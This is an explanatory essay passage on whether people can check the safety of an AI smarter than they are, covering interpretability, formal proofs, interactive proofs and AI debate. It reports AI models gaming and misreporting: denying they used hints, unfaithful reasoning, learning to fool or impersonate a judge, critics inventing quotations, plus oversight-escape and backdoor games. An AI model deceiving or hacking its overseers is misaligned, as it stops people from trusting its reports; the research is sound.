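A defender of Yampolskiy can reply that the detail missing from an explanation may be the one that matters. Suppose the mortgage AI approves everyone who enters a secret code word, and otherwise follows sensible rules. An explanation that described only the sensible rules would be right about almost every applicant, and nobody could tell from it alone that something was missing. Rao's theorem proves that a much simpler explanation is wrong about some input, but it doesn't show which input or whether the error is dangerous.

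Yampolskiy adds that an advanced AI could tell convincing lies and adapt them to what a particular person can understand. Today's language models already give misleading accounts of their decisions, intentionally or not. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes earlier research in which models used hints in a question to reach their answers but denied seeing them.

An explanation can also mislead by sounding responsible. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examined the written reasoning of models told to stay faithful to a source. In 65.1% of Claude Sonnet's reasoning records, the model argued that the source was misinformation and then departed from it. Someone who read the reasoning without seeing the instruction would not know that the model had failed to follow it.

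This is a strong objection to relying on summaries, but it does not apply to a proof about the AI itself. A proof that the mortgage AI never approves an applicant without an income would have to cover applicants who enter the code word. If the AI approved those applicants regardless of income, no valid proof could exist.

The harder problem is finding such a proof for a network that nobody understands. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), by Jason Gross and colleagues, compared proofs about the accuracy of 151 small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Testing every input gave the tightest guarantee but the longest proof. Shorter proofs gave looser guarantees, and proofs that used less understanding of how the network worked tended to be longer. So a lack of understanding could make verification impractical even when a proof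 exists. But an AI could have the understanding needed to write the proof, even if the people who rely on it do not.

ARC doubts that proofs will ever be practical for large networks, because a proof must allow for every possible interaction between a network's parts, including irrelevant ones. It is instead trying to develop "heuristic explanations", which assume that parts are unrelated unless somebody has found a connection. People reason similarly when they estimate that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, although nobody has proved it. For one of the small transformers, this approach gave a figure much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs did.

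However, a newly discovered connection can overturn a heuristic explanation. The secret code word would be such a connection, so the defender's objection applies here too. ARC hopes to search thoroughly enough to make such surprises unlikely. In *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, it calls explaining only a model's key behaviours a relatively unambitious aim, and says that failure would be an important obstacle to interpretability in general.

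### Are the limits of human understanding fixed?

Yampolskiy points out that people have limited attention spans and can hold only about seven items in short-term memory. Parents give young children simplified answers about where babies come from, and a superintelligence might have to simplify even more for us. Yampolskiy also suggests that nobody could understand a concept that required an IQ above 250, since nobody has ever scored that high. These observations make it plausible that some of a superintelligence's reasoning would be too hard for any unaided person to follow. They do not prove it, because nobody has shown that any concept requires a minimum IQ regardless of how much time and help a person has.

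Another of Yampolskiy's arguments looks more like a proof. He argues that a human mind has a finite number of possible states, so it cannot fully understand a mind that has many more. But understanding a system does not require a separate mental state for each of its states. For example, a program that counts through the even numbers has infinitely many states, and a person can understand it quickly.

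People also rarely have to think unaided. Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020), in *The end of science?*, distinguish the limits of an unaided brain from the limits of one helped by writing, mathematics, computers and other people. Scientists use computers to model the climate, which nobody could do in their head. The scientific community collectively understands everything behind the discovery of the Higgs boson, a subatomic particle, though probably no single scientist does. If human knowledge has a limit, Boudry and colleagues expect progress to slow gradually rather than stop suddenly.

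Dividing the work among many people would save time, but it would not be enough for them to understand the network. One person reading the weights of a network with 100 billion parameters, at one a second without sleep, would need about 3,200 years. Ten thousand people could finish in about four months, but someone or something would still have to find the patterns that matter.

Boudry and colleagues argue that anyone who calls a mystery permanent must show that no combination of aids could ever help. This is a reasonable demand of Yampolskiy, who claims the limit is permanent. But it doesn't justify relying on an AI before the necessary aids exist.

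People can sometimes use a theory without grasping it intuitively. *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (Vlerick and Boudry, 2017) gives the example of quantum mechanics, in which a particle can be in two places at once. Physicists may never be able to imagine this, but they can trust their equations because experiments have repeatedly confirmed the predictions. An explanation of a superintelligence's goals would also need an independent test, and that test could not be an experiment that risked disaster.

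Training can help people understand more. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), researchers extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength by playing against itself. Four of the world's top grandmasters studied examples of these concepts, and all four then performed better. But the researchers had first selected concepts they could teach to another AI, so the experiment does not show that people could learn every concept AlphaZero uses.

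Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call a concept "alien" if an AI relies on it and people could never understand it. Their Principle of Explanatory Optimism is a conjecture about a class of intelligent systems that they haven't yet defined precisely. The strong form is that people with enough time, good explanations and suitable tools could understand all the important behaviour of these systems. The weak form is that they could understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer no arguments for either form. Even if the weak form is true, the dangerous behaviour could be in the part that people cannot understand.

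### How well do current methods explain decisions?

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning is "faithful" if it reflects what led to the answer. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a study of 12 models by Young, in which faithfulness ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. Training methods predicted faithfulness better than parameter count did, which suggests that developers may be able to improve it.

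Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether tools for examining it help to predict how a model will respond to a changed prompt. In one case, the language model Gemma misdescribed a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers changed two misleading parameter names in the code from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only one of 30 attempts. A good explanation of the mistake would allow someone to predict that changing the names would make it much rarer.

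Karvonen and colleagues asked another AI to make such predictions from the conversation, with or without one of three tools. None of the tools improved them. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the resulting behaviour, but rarely connected them. One tool describes a model's internal activity in words, and its descriptions explicitly stated the cause in only 0.6% of the cases where the change affected the behaviour.

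The same kinds of tools helped in earlier studies, where researchers deliberately trained a hidden quirk into a model. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that such quirks are easier to find because they show up as ideas that aren't in the prompt. A dangerous tendency that arose naturally might not stand out that way, so success with planted quirks is weak evidence that the tools would detect it.

Training models to predict the effects of changes to their prompts worked better, and the improvement carried over to new kinds of prompts. Training them to explain their behaviour in words produced explanations that helped weaker AIs predict the behaviour but misled stronger ones with confident details that were often wrong.

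Karvonen and colleagues do not know why the three tools failed. The cause of a behaviour may not be visible in a model's internal activity, in which case researchers would have to study its weights or the circuits they form. Or the activity may contain the information, but current tools cannot extract it. The failure would not be permanent in either case, because developers have access to their models' weights and can build better tools.

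## When is checking an answer easier than producing it?

People can sometimes trust an answer without knowing how anyone found it, because they can check the answer itself. A sudoku may take hours to solve, but anyone can confirm a finished grid by checking that each of its 27 rows, columns and boxes contains every digit from 1 to 9. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives this example and also that of a website like Instagram. A team of engineers takes years to build such a site, but people can quickly see whether it works.

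Checking an answer can take far less effort than producing it. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) describes multiplying two 1,000-digit primes and giving somebody only the product. Recovering the primes is practically impossible, but checking a proposed pair takes a split second, because a computer only has to multiply them. Examples like this are the basis of the main theoretical reply to the claim that a weaker mind cannot assess a stronger one.

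### What P versus NP asks

The two primes and the finished grid are examples of the short certificates that define the class NP. P versus NP is the question of whether every problem in NP also has an efficient algorithm for finding the answer.

The P versus NP question was still open in early December 2026, though Anthropic and OpenAI had each proved a related conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, on 23 November. That conjecture concerns the permanent, a number calculated from a square grid of numbers by adding and multiplying. The proofs show that the number of additions and multiplications needed grows faster than any fixed power of the grid's size. Researchers have seen the conjecture as a warm-up for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s, as Aaronson explains in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026).

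Checking a superintelligence's answers does not depend on P and NP being different, because answers that are feasible to check would remain so even if they were also easy to find. If P equalled NP, there would even be a polynomial-time algorithm for proving that a ReLU network has no forbidden outputs, though it might be too slow to use in practice.

Safety claims often belong to coNP, and most computer scientists believe that some true claims in this class have no short proof that can be checked quickly.

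### Proof by questioning

A checker who asks questions can confirm some claims that have no known short certificate. *Computational Complexity* (Arora and Barak, 2007) gives the example of Marla, who tells Arthur she can taste the difference between Coke and Pepsi. While her back is turned, Arthur pours one into each of two cups, choosing at random which goes on the left. Marla tastes them and says which is which. If she were guessing, her chance of being right 50 times in a row would be about one in 10¹⁵, so 50 correct answers can convince Arthur even if the drinks taste the same to him.

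A similar test works for graphs, which are sets of dots with lines joining some of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if renumbering the dots of one turns it into the other. The renumbering is a certificate that they are isomorphic. But when Ji, Natarajan and colleagues wrote *MIP∗=RE* (2020), nobody knew whether there was always a short certificate that two graphs are *not* isomorphic. A powerful prover can convince a checker by answering questions instead:

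1. The checker secretly picks one of the two graphs at random.
2. The checker shuffles the numbers on its dots and shows the prover the result.
3. The prover says which graph the checker picked.
4. The checker rejects the claim if the prover is wrong, and otherwise starts another round.

If the graphs are different, the prover can always work out which one matches the shuffled graph. If they are the same, the shuffled graph is equally likely to have come from either, so the prover can only guess. A dishonest prover passes 20 rounds with probability 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million.

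Greater intelligence does not help the dishonest prover, because the shuffled graph contains no information about which graph the checker picked. The checker never has to solve the prover's problem.

The questions must be unpredictable. Arora and Barak show that if the checker makes no random choices, questioning adds nothing to NP, because a written record of a successful conversation would already be a certificate. The same is true if the checker demands zero chance of accepting a false claim, so insisting on certainty gives up everything that questioning adds. However, more rounds can make the chance of error as small as anyone likes.

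A prover who could see which graph the checker picked would always pass, and a superintelligence might look for a way to do so. But another version of the test needs no secrets. Suppose each graph has 10 dots and no symmetries, so that renumbering the dots gives 3,628,800 versions of it. If the graphs are isomorphic, they share the same versions. Otherwise, they have twice as many between them. The checker announces a random rule that sorts graphs into 2²⁴ boxes (about 16.8 million), then a random box. The prover must find a version of either graph that belongs in that box and show the renumbering that produces it.

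The prover can meet the checker's challenge at least a third of the time if the graphs are different, but at most 22% of the time if they are isomorphic. After enough rounds, the checker can tell which is the case. This works even if the prover sees all of the checker's choices, as long as it could not predict them beforehand.

### How much can a weak checker confirm?

IP, short for "interactive proof", is the class of questions for which a prover can establish every "yes" by answering an efficient checker's questions, with a small chance of error. IP equals PSPACE, which contains coNP. Whether a ReLU network has no forbidden outputs is a coNP question, so a checker can confirm a "yes" by questioning a prover, even if there is no short certificate.

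The central trick turns a claim about every input into a claim about a sum. Suppose each input to a system consists of 100 true-or-false values, and a logical formula is true for exactly the unsafe inputs. The system is safe if the number of unsafe inputs is 0, but the checker cannot try all 2¹⁰⁰ inputs to count them.

The prover and checker can rewrite the formula as arithmetic. With 1 for true and 0 for false, "not A" becomes 1 − a, "A and B" becomes ab, and "A or B" becomes 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b). The resulting expression equals 1 for an unsafe input and 0 for a safe one. It also has a value when a is another number, such as 5, so the checker can ask about values that don't correspond to any real input. To keep the numbers manageable, the prover and checker use only remainders after division by an agreed prime slightly above 2¹⁰⁰.

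1. The prover claims that the expression adds up to 0 over all the inputs.
2. The prover adds it up again but leaves a as an unknown, which gives a short polynomial in a. The checker substitutes 0 and then 1 for a, and confirms that the two results add up to the claimed total.
3. The checker picks a random number and substitutes it for a. The result is the total that the prover must now defend, with a fixed at that number.
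4. They do the same for each of the other variables. When every variable has a number, the checker works out the original expression and compares it with the prover's last claim.

If the system is unsafe, the correct polynomial would fail the check in step 2, so a dishonest prover must send a wrong one. Two different short polynomials have the same value at only a few points, so the wrong one almost certainly differs from the correct one at the random number. That leaves the prover with another false claim to defend, and the checker can test the last claim directly. If no variable appears more than ten times in the formula, the prover has less than one chance in 10²⁷ of deceiving the checker. Extending the method to all of PSPACE takes further steps.

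The theorem assumes that the prover has unlimited computing power. Even such a prover could not reliably get a false claim accepted, so the protection against deception is very strong. But an honest prover who follows the steps above may have to add up 2¹⁰⁰ terms, and no superintelligence could do that one term at a time. IP = PSPACE therefore shows that our weakness as checkers would not prevent a real AI from convincing us of every true claim about safety, but the AI's own limited computing power might.

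Two provers can establish even more if the checker questions them separately. Ji and colleagues describe a graph in which every dot has the same number of lines. The provers claim they can colour each dot red or blue so that at least 90% of the lines join dots of different colours. The checker picks a line at random and asks each prover for the colour of the dot at one end, choosing the end at random for each prover. The answers must match if both provers get the same dot, and must differ otherwise.

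Honest provers can pass at least 95% of the time. If no colouring gets above 60%, dishonest provers pass at most 90% of the time, so repeating the test exposes them. The checker hears only two colours per round, however large the graph is. The provers can agree on a strategy in advance, but they must not communicate once the questions start. If they were copies of the same AI, somebody would have to prevent them from communicating.

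The provers can also share entangled quantum particles. Entanglement makes their measurements correlate in ways that ordinary shared information cannot, but it does not let them send messages. The checker is still an ordinary computer. MIP∗ is the class of questions whose "yes" answers such provers can establish. Ji and colleagues proved that MIP∗ equals RE, the class of questions for which an unlimited search would eventually confirm every "yes".

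| Who tries to convince the checker | What an efficient checker can confirm |
|---|---|
| One prover with a written certificate | NP |
| One prover who answers unpredictable questions | PSPACE |
| Two or more provers who cannot communicate | NEXP, where written certificates can be exponentially long |
| Two or more provers who cannot communicate but share entanglement | RE, which includes the halting problem |

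In the last case, the provers could convince the checker that a program stops, even if running it would take longer than the age of the universe. If the program never stops, they have at most a 50% chance of convincing the checker in each round that it does. This doesn't contradict Turing's theorem, because the checker has no algorithm for the halting problem and relies on provers with unlimited power.

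MIP∗ = RE would also be of limited use for showing that a program is safe. If a program will eventually open the safe, the provers can prove it. But RE does not include the question of whether an arbitrary program will keep the safe shut forever, so no method of this kind can confirm every program that does. No one could build the provers in full generality, so the result is best read as evidence of how little a checker needs to understand. Some proposals for debate between AIs use the same basic idea on a much smaller scale.

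### The Riemann hypothesis proof

Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a real case in which people confirmed an AI's answer without understanding all of it. Claimed proofs of the hypothesis appear every year, and almost all are wrong (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). Experts had no paper to read for this one. According to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), Alpöge explained that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

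The Lean and Mathlib communities could still certify the proof because they had a precise statement of the hypothesis. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, reported adding this statement to Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics, more than a year before Alpöge released the proof, so the AI could not choose a convenient wording. There is no comparably precise statement of what it means for an AI to be safe.

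The communities also had a certificate, which filled 175,187 files. They couldn't have counted on having one, since a true statement may have no proof, or only one that is far too long. But the first proof found may be much longer than necessary. Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length.

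Finally, they had checkers that they could trust. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes four tests of the original proof:

- Every file compiled.
- The theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. A dishonest prover could otherwise have slipped in the conclusion as an extra axiom.
- Lean's kernel, the part that checks each step, accepted every file.
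- Nanoda, a kernel that somebody else had written independently, accepted all 1,484,729 definitions and theorems on which the results depend.

The Lean and Mathlib communities ran further checkers, written in several programming languages, on an exported copy of the proof. The copy could not run code, so malicious instructions hidden in the original files could not interfere. One of these checkers, like Breitner's, comes with a proof of its own correctness. Both proofs assume that set theory is consistent.

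People took longer to understand the proof. Rubinstein used three AI systems to help write a guide to it, and two days after the release the guide had reached 265 pages but still relied on 13 statements it did not prove. Torres reports that at about the same time, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis. The draft had no formal version, and readers using AI models reported problems within hours. Readers can quickly point out an error in such a draft, but they have no similarly quick way to establish that it contains none.

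### Wentworth's objection

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argues that NP problems do not show that checking an answer is generally easier than finding one. NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so it is unsurprising that checking is easier than finding for many of them. His counterexample is the halting problem. It is easy to write a program that stops, but no algorithm can tell whether an arbitrary program will.

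Multiplying two large primes is easy, but someone who sees only the product has no known practical way to confirm that it has exactly two prime factors.

In this example, the person who made the number can hand over the primes. Likewise, someone who deliberately writes a program that stops can usually explain why it stops. If the explanation is missing or too complicated, the checker can refuse the program and ask for a clearer one. Similarly, because it is hard to tell whether arbitrary web code is harmless, many websites accept visitors' posts only in a simpler format that can do much less.

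Another reply, from mathematics, is that the checker can run any algorithm that always answers a yes-or-no question correctly, so checking an answer is never harder than working it out. Wentworth's counterexample instead compares making one program with judging every program. The reply is less helpful when the checker has much less computing power than the AI or doesn't know what algorithm the AI used.

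Wentworth thinks that refusing unclear cases would not work well against an adversary, who would look for a program that seems clear but isn't. The everyday examples also look weaker if missing a single flaw would be disastrous. Reviewing a scientific paper is easier than writing one partly because nobody expects reviewers to catch every mistake. Anyone can see whether a website like Instagram loads, but establishing that it has no security holes is much harder. Writing secure software may be easier than confirming that somebody else's is secure.

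This objection is strong against a checker who relies on judgement, because an adversary can exploit mistakes in judgement. It is much weaker against a formal certificate, because a correct proof checker will reject a false proof, even one an adversary chose because it looks convincing to people.

Others reply that people can get help with finding flaws. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the AI safety researcher Jan Leike considers an AI that writes an entire code base whose bugs are too subtle for people to find reliably. If a second AI points out a possible bug, a person can judge whether it is real much more easily than they could have found it themselves. If the bug is a security hole, the second AI could even prove it is real by breaking into a test copy.

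How much this helps depends on whether people can recognise every important flaw once someone points it out. Most known hidden flaws in software are easy to understand once explained. But Wentworth argues that this is weak evidence, because people would seldom notice flaws they could not recognise. Researchers can get better evidence by having one team plant flaws and measuring how much time and expertise another team needs to confirm them. This would show whether the difficulty grows quickly as the flaws become more sophisticated, though it would not settle what a superintelligence could hide.

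Even if every reported flaw could be confirmed perfectly, fixing them all would not prove that the system is safe. The search may have missed something, or the AI that ran it may have withheld what it found.

Asking for a proof doesn't fully solve the problem either, because the developers of a neural network usually have none to give. They train the network until it performs well, and the training doesn't produce an explanation of why it is safe. They are like someone who finds a huge number and hopes it is the product of two primes, but doesn't know its factors. A superintelligence might be able to find a proof for them, if the network is safe and a short enough proof exists.

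## Can people check the safety of an AI smarter than they are?

Without a precise statement of safety to prove, people may have to judge an AI's conduct for themselves. They might ask whether a particular output is good, for example whether a contract the AI drafted contains a mistake. Or they might ask whether the AI will ever do serious harm.

A single example can show that an AI is unsafe, but not that it is safe. If an AI helps somebody make a weapon, it is unsafe, and a person can recognise this without being as clever as the AI. A thousand good contracts written by the same AI would not show what it would do in a situation nobody has tried.

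Judging one output can be hard too. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes tasks of increasing difficulty. People can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling an image. They can't demonstrate others, such as making a robot do a backflip, but can recognise success. In harder tasks, the output may have a flaw that people would miss without help. An AI could point it out, but its criticism might also be flawed.

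### Debate between two AIs

Irving and colleagues proposed that two AIs should argue before a human judge:

1. Both AIs see a question, and each gives an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements.
3. The judge picks the one that said the most useful true thing.
4. Training rewards the winner at the loser's expense, so both learn to win more often.

The proposal depends on the claim that in such a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Suppose Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali, which is warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge now only has to assess one small point about passports, rather than compare every destination in the world.

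In theory, debate can settle very hard questions. Irving and colleagues proved that if both sides play perfectly, an efficient judge can reach the right answer to any question in PSPACE. For example, one debater, Alice, might state how many prime numbers have at most 300 bits, and how many of those are in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong too, so her opponent, Bob, picks that half and they divide it again. After about 300 rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime.

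A single prover who answers questions can also establish any claim in PSPACE, but that method turns the claim into arithmetic, which requires a formula. A person may be able to judge whether a contract clause is fair without being able to write a formula for fairness. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that the single-prover theorem fails when the answer depends on such judgements. Having two provers compete avoids this problem.

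The judge may not have to read much of the debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows that if a debate can settle a question, the judge needs to look at very few points in the transcript. Doubling the length of the question adds only a fixed number of points to look at.

Irving and colleagues' theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge is right about the final point. Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which two AIs argued about handwritten digits by revealing pixels to an image classifier that acted as judge. With six pixels revealed, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. The debaters could not lie about the pixels they chose to reveal, but evidence about an AI's conduct may be less trustworthy.

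### Errors that neither side can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports that in trials with human debaters and judges, a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Both debaters know the conclusion is false, but neither knows which step is wrong. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody is known to have factored. A quick test shows that it has prime factors, without finding them. A dishonest debater claims that it has none, and divides the claim into two:

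- There is no prime factor below some number X.
- There is no prime factor above X.

The honest debater knows that at least one of these statements is false, but may not be able to tell which without factoring the number. If the debaters keep dividing the range, they will almost certainly end up at a small range that contains no factor. The dishonest debater's last statement is then true, so the judge has no reason to reject it.

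Barnes and Christiano think a judge could see through this example, because the honest debater could explain that factoring is hard. But they constructed obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they were studying, and saw no way to distinguish these from honest arguments. If an argument has a million steps and one is wrong, a judge who checks a thousand steps at random has a 0.1% chance of finding the error. An honest argument of the same length would look almost identical, and a dishonest opponent could insist that it contained an error somewhere.

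The problem greatly reduces what people can reliably establish through debate. Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters have limited computing power, people can trust debate only for claims in a class called MA. These are roughly the claims with a written certificate that a checker can confirm quickly using random choices. An expert can be justifiably confident of many things without being able to write an argument that a layperson could check. Similarly, an AI might know that a plan is dangerous but be unable to give people an argument they could check.

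### Writing out the whole argument

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras avoid obfuscation by making Alice write out every step of her argument. Bob names one step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If Alice drafted a long contract, the judge might have to read only the sentence in dispute. An honest debater needs little more computing than the argument itself takes, and having much more does not help a dishonest one. The number of human judgements does not grow with the length of the argument.

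The theorems make several assumptions:

- People could check the whole argument step by step if they had enough time.
- The debaters can accurately predict how people would judge any step.
- Human judgement of a single step is the standard of correctness.
- If people's judgements vary, small changes in how they judge each step cannot have a large effect on the conclusion.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues make the last assumption precise with a number K. If the probability of each judgement changes by at most 1%, the probability of the final answer must change by less than K%. The number of judgements needed grows with K². Even when K is 1, the published protocol requires millions of judgements of the disputed step, though a version they checked in Lean uses different constants.

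Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of an AI, Alice, reviewing studies of whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice leaves out a study and estimates that 75% of people would say it has a serious flaw. If an opponent, Bob, disputes this estimate, a group of people examine the study, and Alice wins if the share who see a serious flaw is close enough to 75%. This tests whether Alice predicted people's opinions correctly, but people could all miss the same mistake. The paper lists such errors by judges as an open problem. The method also can't help with anything an AI knows but can't break into steps people could check.

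### Estimating where the error is

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method in which Bob does not have to find the error. Alice divides her claim into subclaims, and Bob estimates the probability that each is true. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. They repeat the process with that subclaim until they reach one that a person can judge. Alice gets a larger reward the further off Bob's estimates are, but only if she is right about whether they are too high or too low.

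Suppose Alice makes ten subclaims and exactly one is false, but neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true, but is still sure that Alice's overall claim is false. Whichever subclaim Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only ten percentage points and she gains little. If she does the same in the next round, his error shrinks to about one percentage point.

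An honest Bob can therefore limit what a dishonest Alice gains on average. To guarantee this, he may need much more computing power than she does, by a factor that includes 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of subclaims per round. With ten subclaims, 2³ᵠ is over a billion, so each round must have few subclaims. The guarantee also requires that Bob can adapt to Alice's strategy during training and that humans judge the last round correctly.

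For an honest Alice to win, she must know the answer to every subclaim, and her argument must be "stable". This means that small errors about the subclaims have only a limited effect on the conclusion. If each subclaim has at most a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a ρ% chance of being wrong, where ρ is a fixed number. Say two-thirds of all studies find that a drug works, and Alice claims that most do. Then ρ is 4, because many studies would have to be wrong to change the majority. If a conclusion requires ten subclaims to be true, ρ is 10, because a single false one defeats it. (The first version of the theorem had a mistake in its definition of stability, which a July 2026 version corrects.)

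Stability strongly affects how many debates training requires. Over d rounds, developers need on the order of ρᵈ debates to get a useful signal. With ten subclaims per round and six rounds, they need about 64 debates if ρ is 2, but about a million if ρ is 10, which is no better than choosing subclaims at random.

This makes it hard to use the method to show that an AI will never do serious harm. The obvious way to divide that claim is into one subclaim for each situation. A single dangerous situation would make the whole claim false, so ρ is as large as the number of subclaims. A claim supported by many separate pieces of evidence about the AI's goals could be more stable, but it would not rule out every exception. The theorem also guarantees correct answers only to nearly all questions of the kind used in training, so an AI that gave a disastrous answer to one question in a billion could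 meet that standard.

### How well do weaker judges do?

The theorems take human judgement as given, so experiments are needed to measure how well real people judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports several experiments with a total of 507 people. The participants chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar topic, such as mirror life, then read a debate between two copies of the language model Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. When groups of judges used weighted voting, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

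These are real improvements, but guessing would give 50% accuracy. Carro and colleagues also tested "consultancy", in which a single AI argues for an assigned answer. Accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, which could easily be due to chance. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), human judges in an earlier consultancy experiment made many of their errors because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

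Debate helped AI judges less consistently. The accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 rose from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from about 85% to 79%, though the fall was not statistically significant.

Consultancy can look worse than it should if the consultant has to defend an answer it believes is wrong. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) therefore let a stronger AI defend its own solution to a coding or logic problem. In some runs, a critic could also agree or disagree. In both cases, a weaker AI judged whether the solution was correct. The table shows how much the critic changed the judge's score, which combines how well the judge identified correct solutions and how well it identified incorrect ones.

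| Stronger AI | Problems it solved alone | Judge | Problems it solved alone | Change in judge's score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.5% | Gemini 3 Flash | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 60.5% | Claude Opus 4.5 | 28.8% | +15.7 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 73.7% | Qwen3.5-35B | 65.2% | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 67.7% | gpt-oss-20B | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 65.2% | Qwen3-4B | 52.0% | −0.2 |

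Debate helped even where the judge could solve few of the problems itself. In the three pairs where it helped, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's points instead of just summarising them. The judges accepted fewer wrong solutions because a critic could show them something concrete, such as an input that made a program fail. Elasky and colleagues treat this explanation as a hypothesis because they had only five pairs.

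*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) found that AI judges without help tend to miss faults in solutions to problems they can't solve themselves. Very weak judges may get more help from AIs that collaborate than from AIs that debate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), the weakest judges did 6.3% better on average when two AIs worked through their disagreement together than when the AIs debated, though stronger judges did slightly worse.

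### What happens when an AI learns to please the judge

A judge may be accurate until an AI trains against it and learns which mistakes the judge misses. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small language models to get an AI judge to accept their answers to school mathematics problems. In one case, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 68% to 100%, while the share that were correct fell from 33% to 9%. With a larger judge from the same model family, acceptance rose from 47% to 58% and accuracy stayed at 33%.

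Better judges were generally harder to fool. But Wang could not establish whether this depended on the judge's own ability or on the gap between the judge and the model. The difference matters because the gap between people and AI may keep growing even if people become no worse at judging. All but one of the judges were at least as large as the model they judged, so the experiments provide little evidence about much weaker judges.

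Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested debate as a remedy. They trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as judge. Without a critic, the model learned to insert comments impersonating the judge, and its accuracy eventually fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one, and then stayed near its peak. A model trained with the correct answers reached 77.3%.

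The critic also learned to exploit the judge. When it could write as much as it liked, it won almost every debate by writing long criticisms, so Kenton and colleagues limited it to 150 words. With an even weaker judge, it invented quotations and errors. In a separate test, they rewarded a critic for persuading the judge of the correct verdict, and it improved only slowly. These results suggest that refuting a lie may not always be easier than telling one, even in mathematics, where there is a definite answer.

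### Success rates as the gap grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how the success of oversight changes with the gap in ability between the overseer and the system it oversees. They had language models play four games in which one side tries to escape oversight and the other tries to stop it. They measured general ability by Elo ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. If one model is rated 400 points above another, people should prefer its answer about 91% of the time.

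They then fitted lines to the results and calculated the chance that oversight would succeed across such a gap. The calculation allows for oversight in steps, where each trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Oversight has to succeed at every step, so adding steps does not always improve the chance of success. The table gives that chance with the best number of steps.

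| Game | What the overseer has to do | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the right answer after hearing both sides | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the player who is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot hidden harmful behaviour in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated scenario | 9.4% |

The result for debate looks much better than the others, but a judge could be right 50% of the time by guessing. Stronger judges did better in the debate game, while stronger debaters were no better at misleading judges. In Backdoor Code, greater ability helped the attacker more than the overseer. This was mainly because stronger attackers wrote working backdoors more often, not because their backdoors were harder to spot.

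These estimates come from four simplified games and from models that researchers had told to be deceptive, so they are not the odds of controlling a real superintelligence. But they show that a chain of overseers can be unreliable even if each is only slightly weaker than the AI it oversees. Engels and colleagues also point out that risk accumulates if oversight has to succeed repeatedly, as it does when an AI modifies itself many times.

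### Gaps larger than any yet tested

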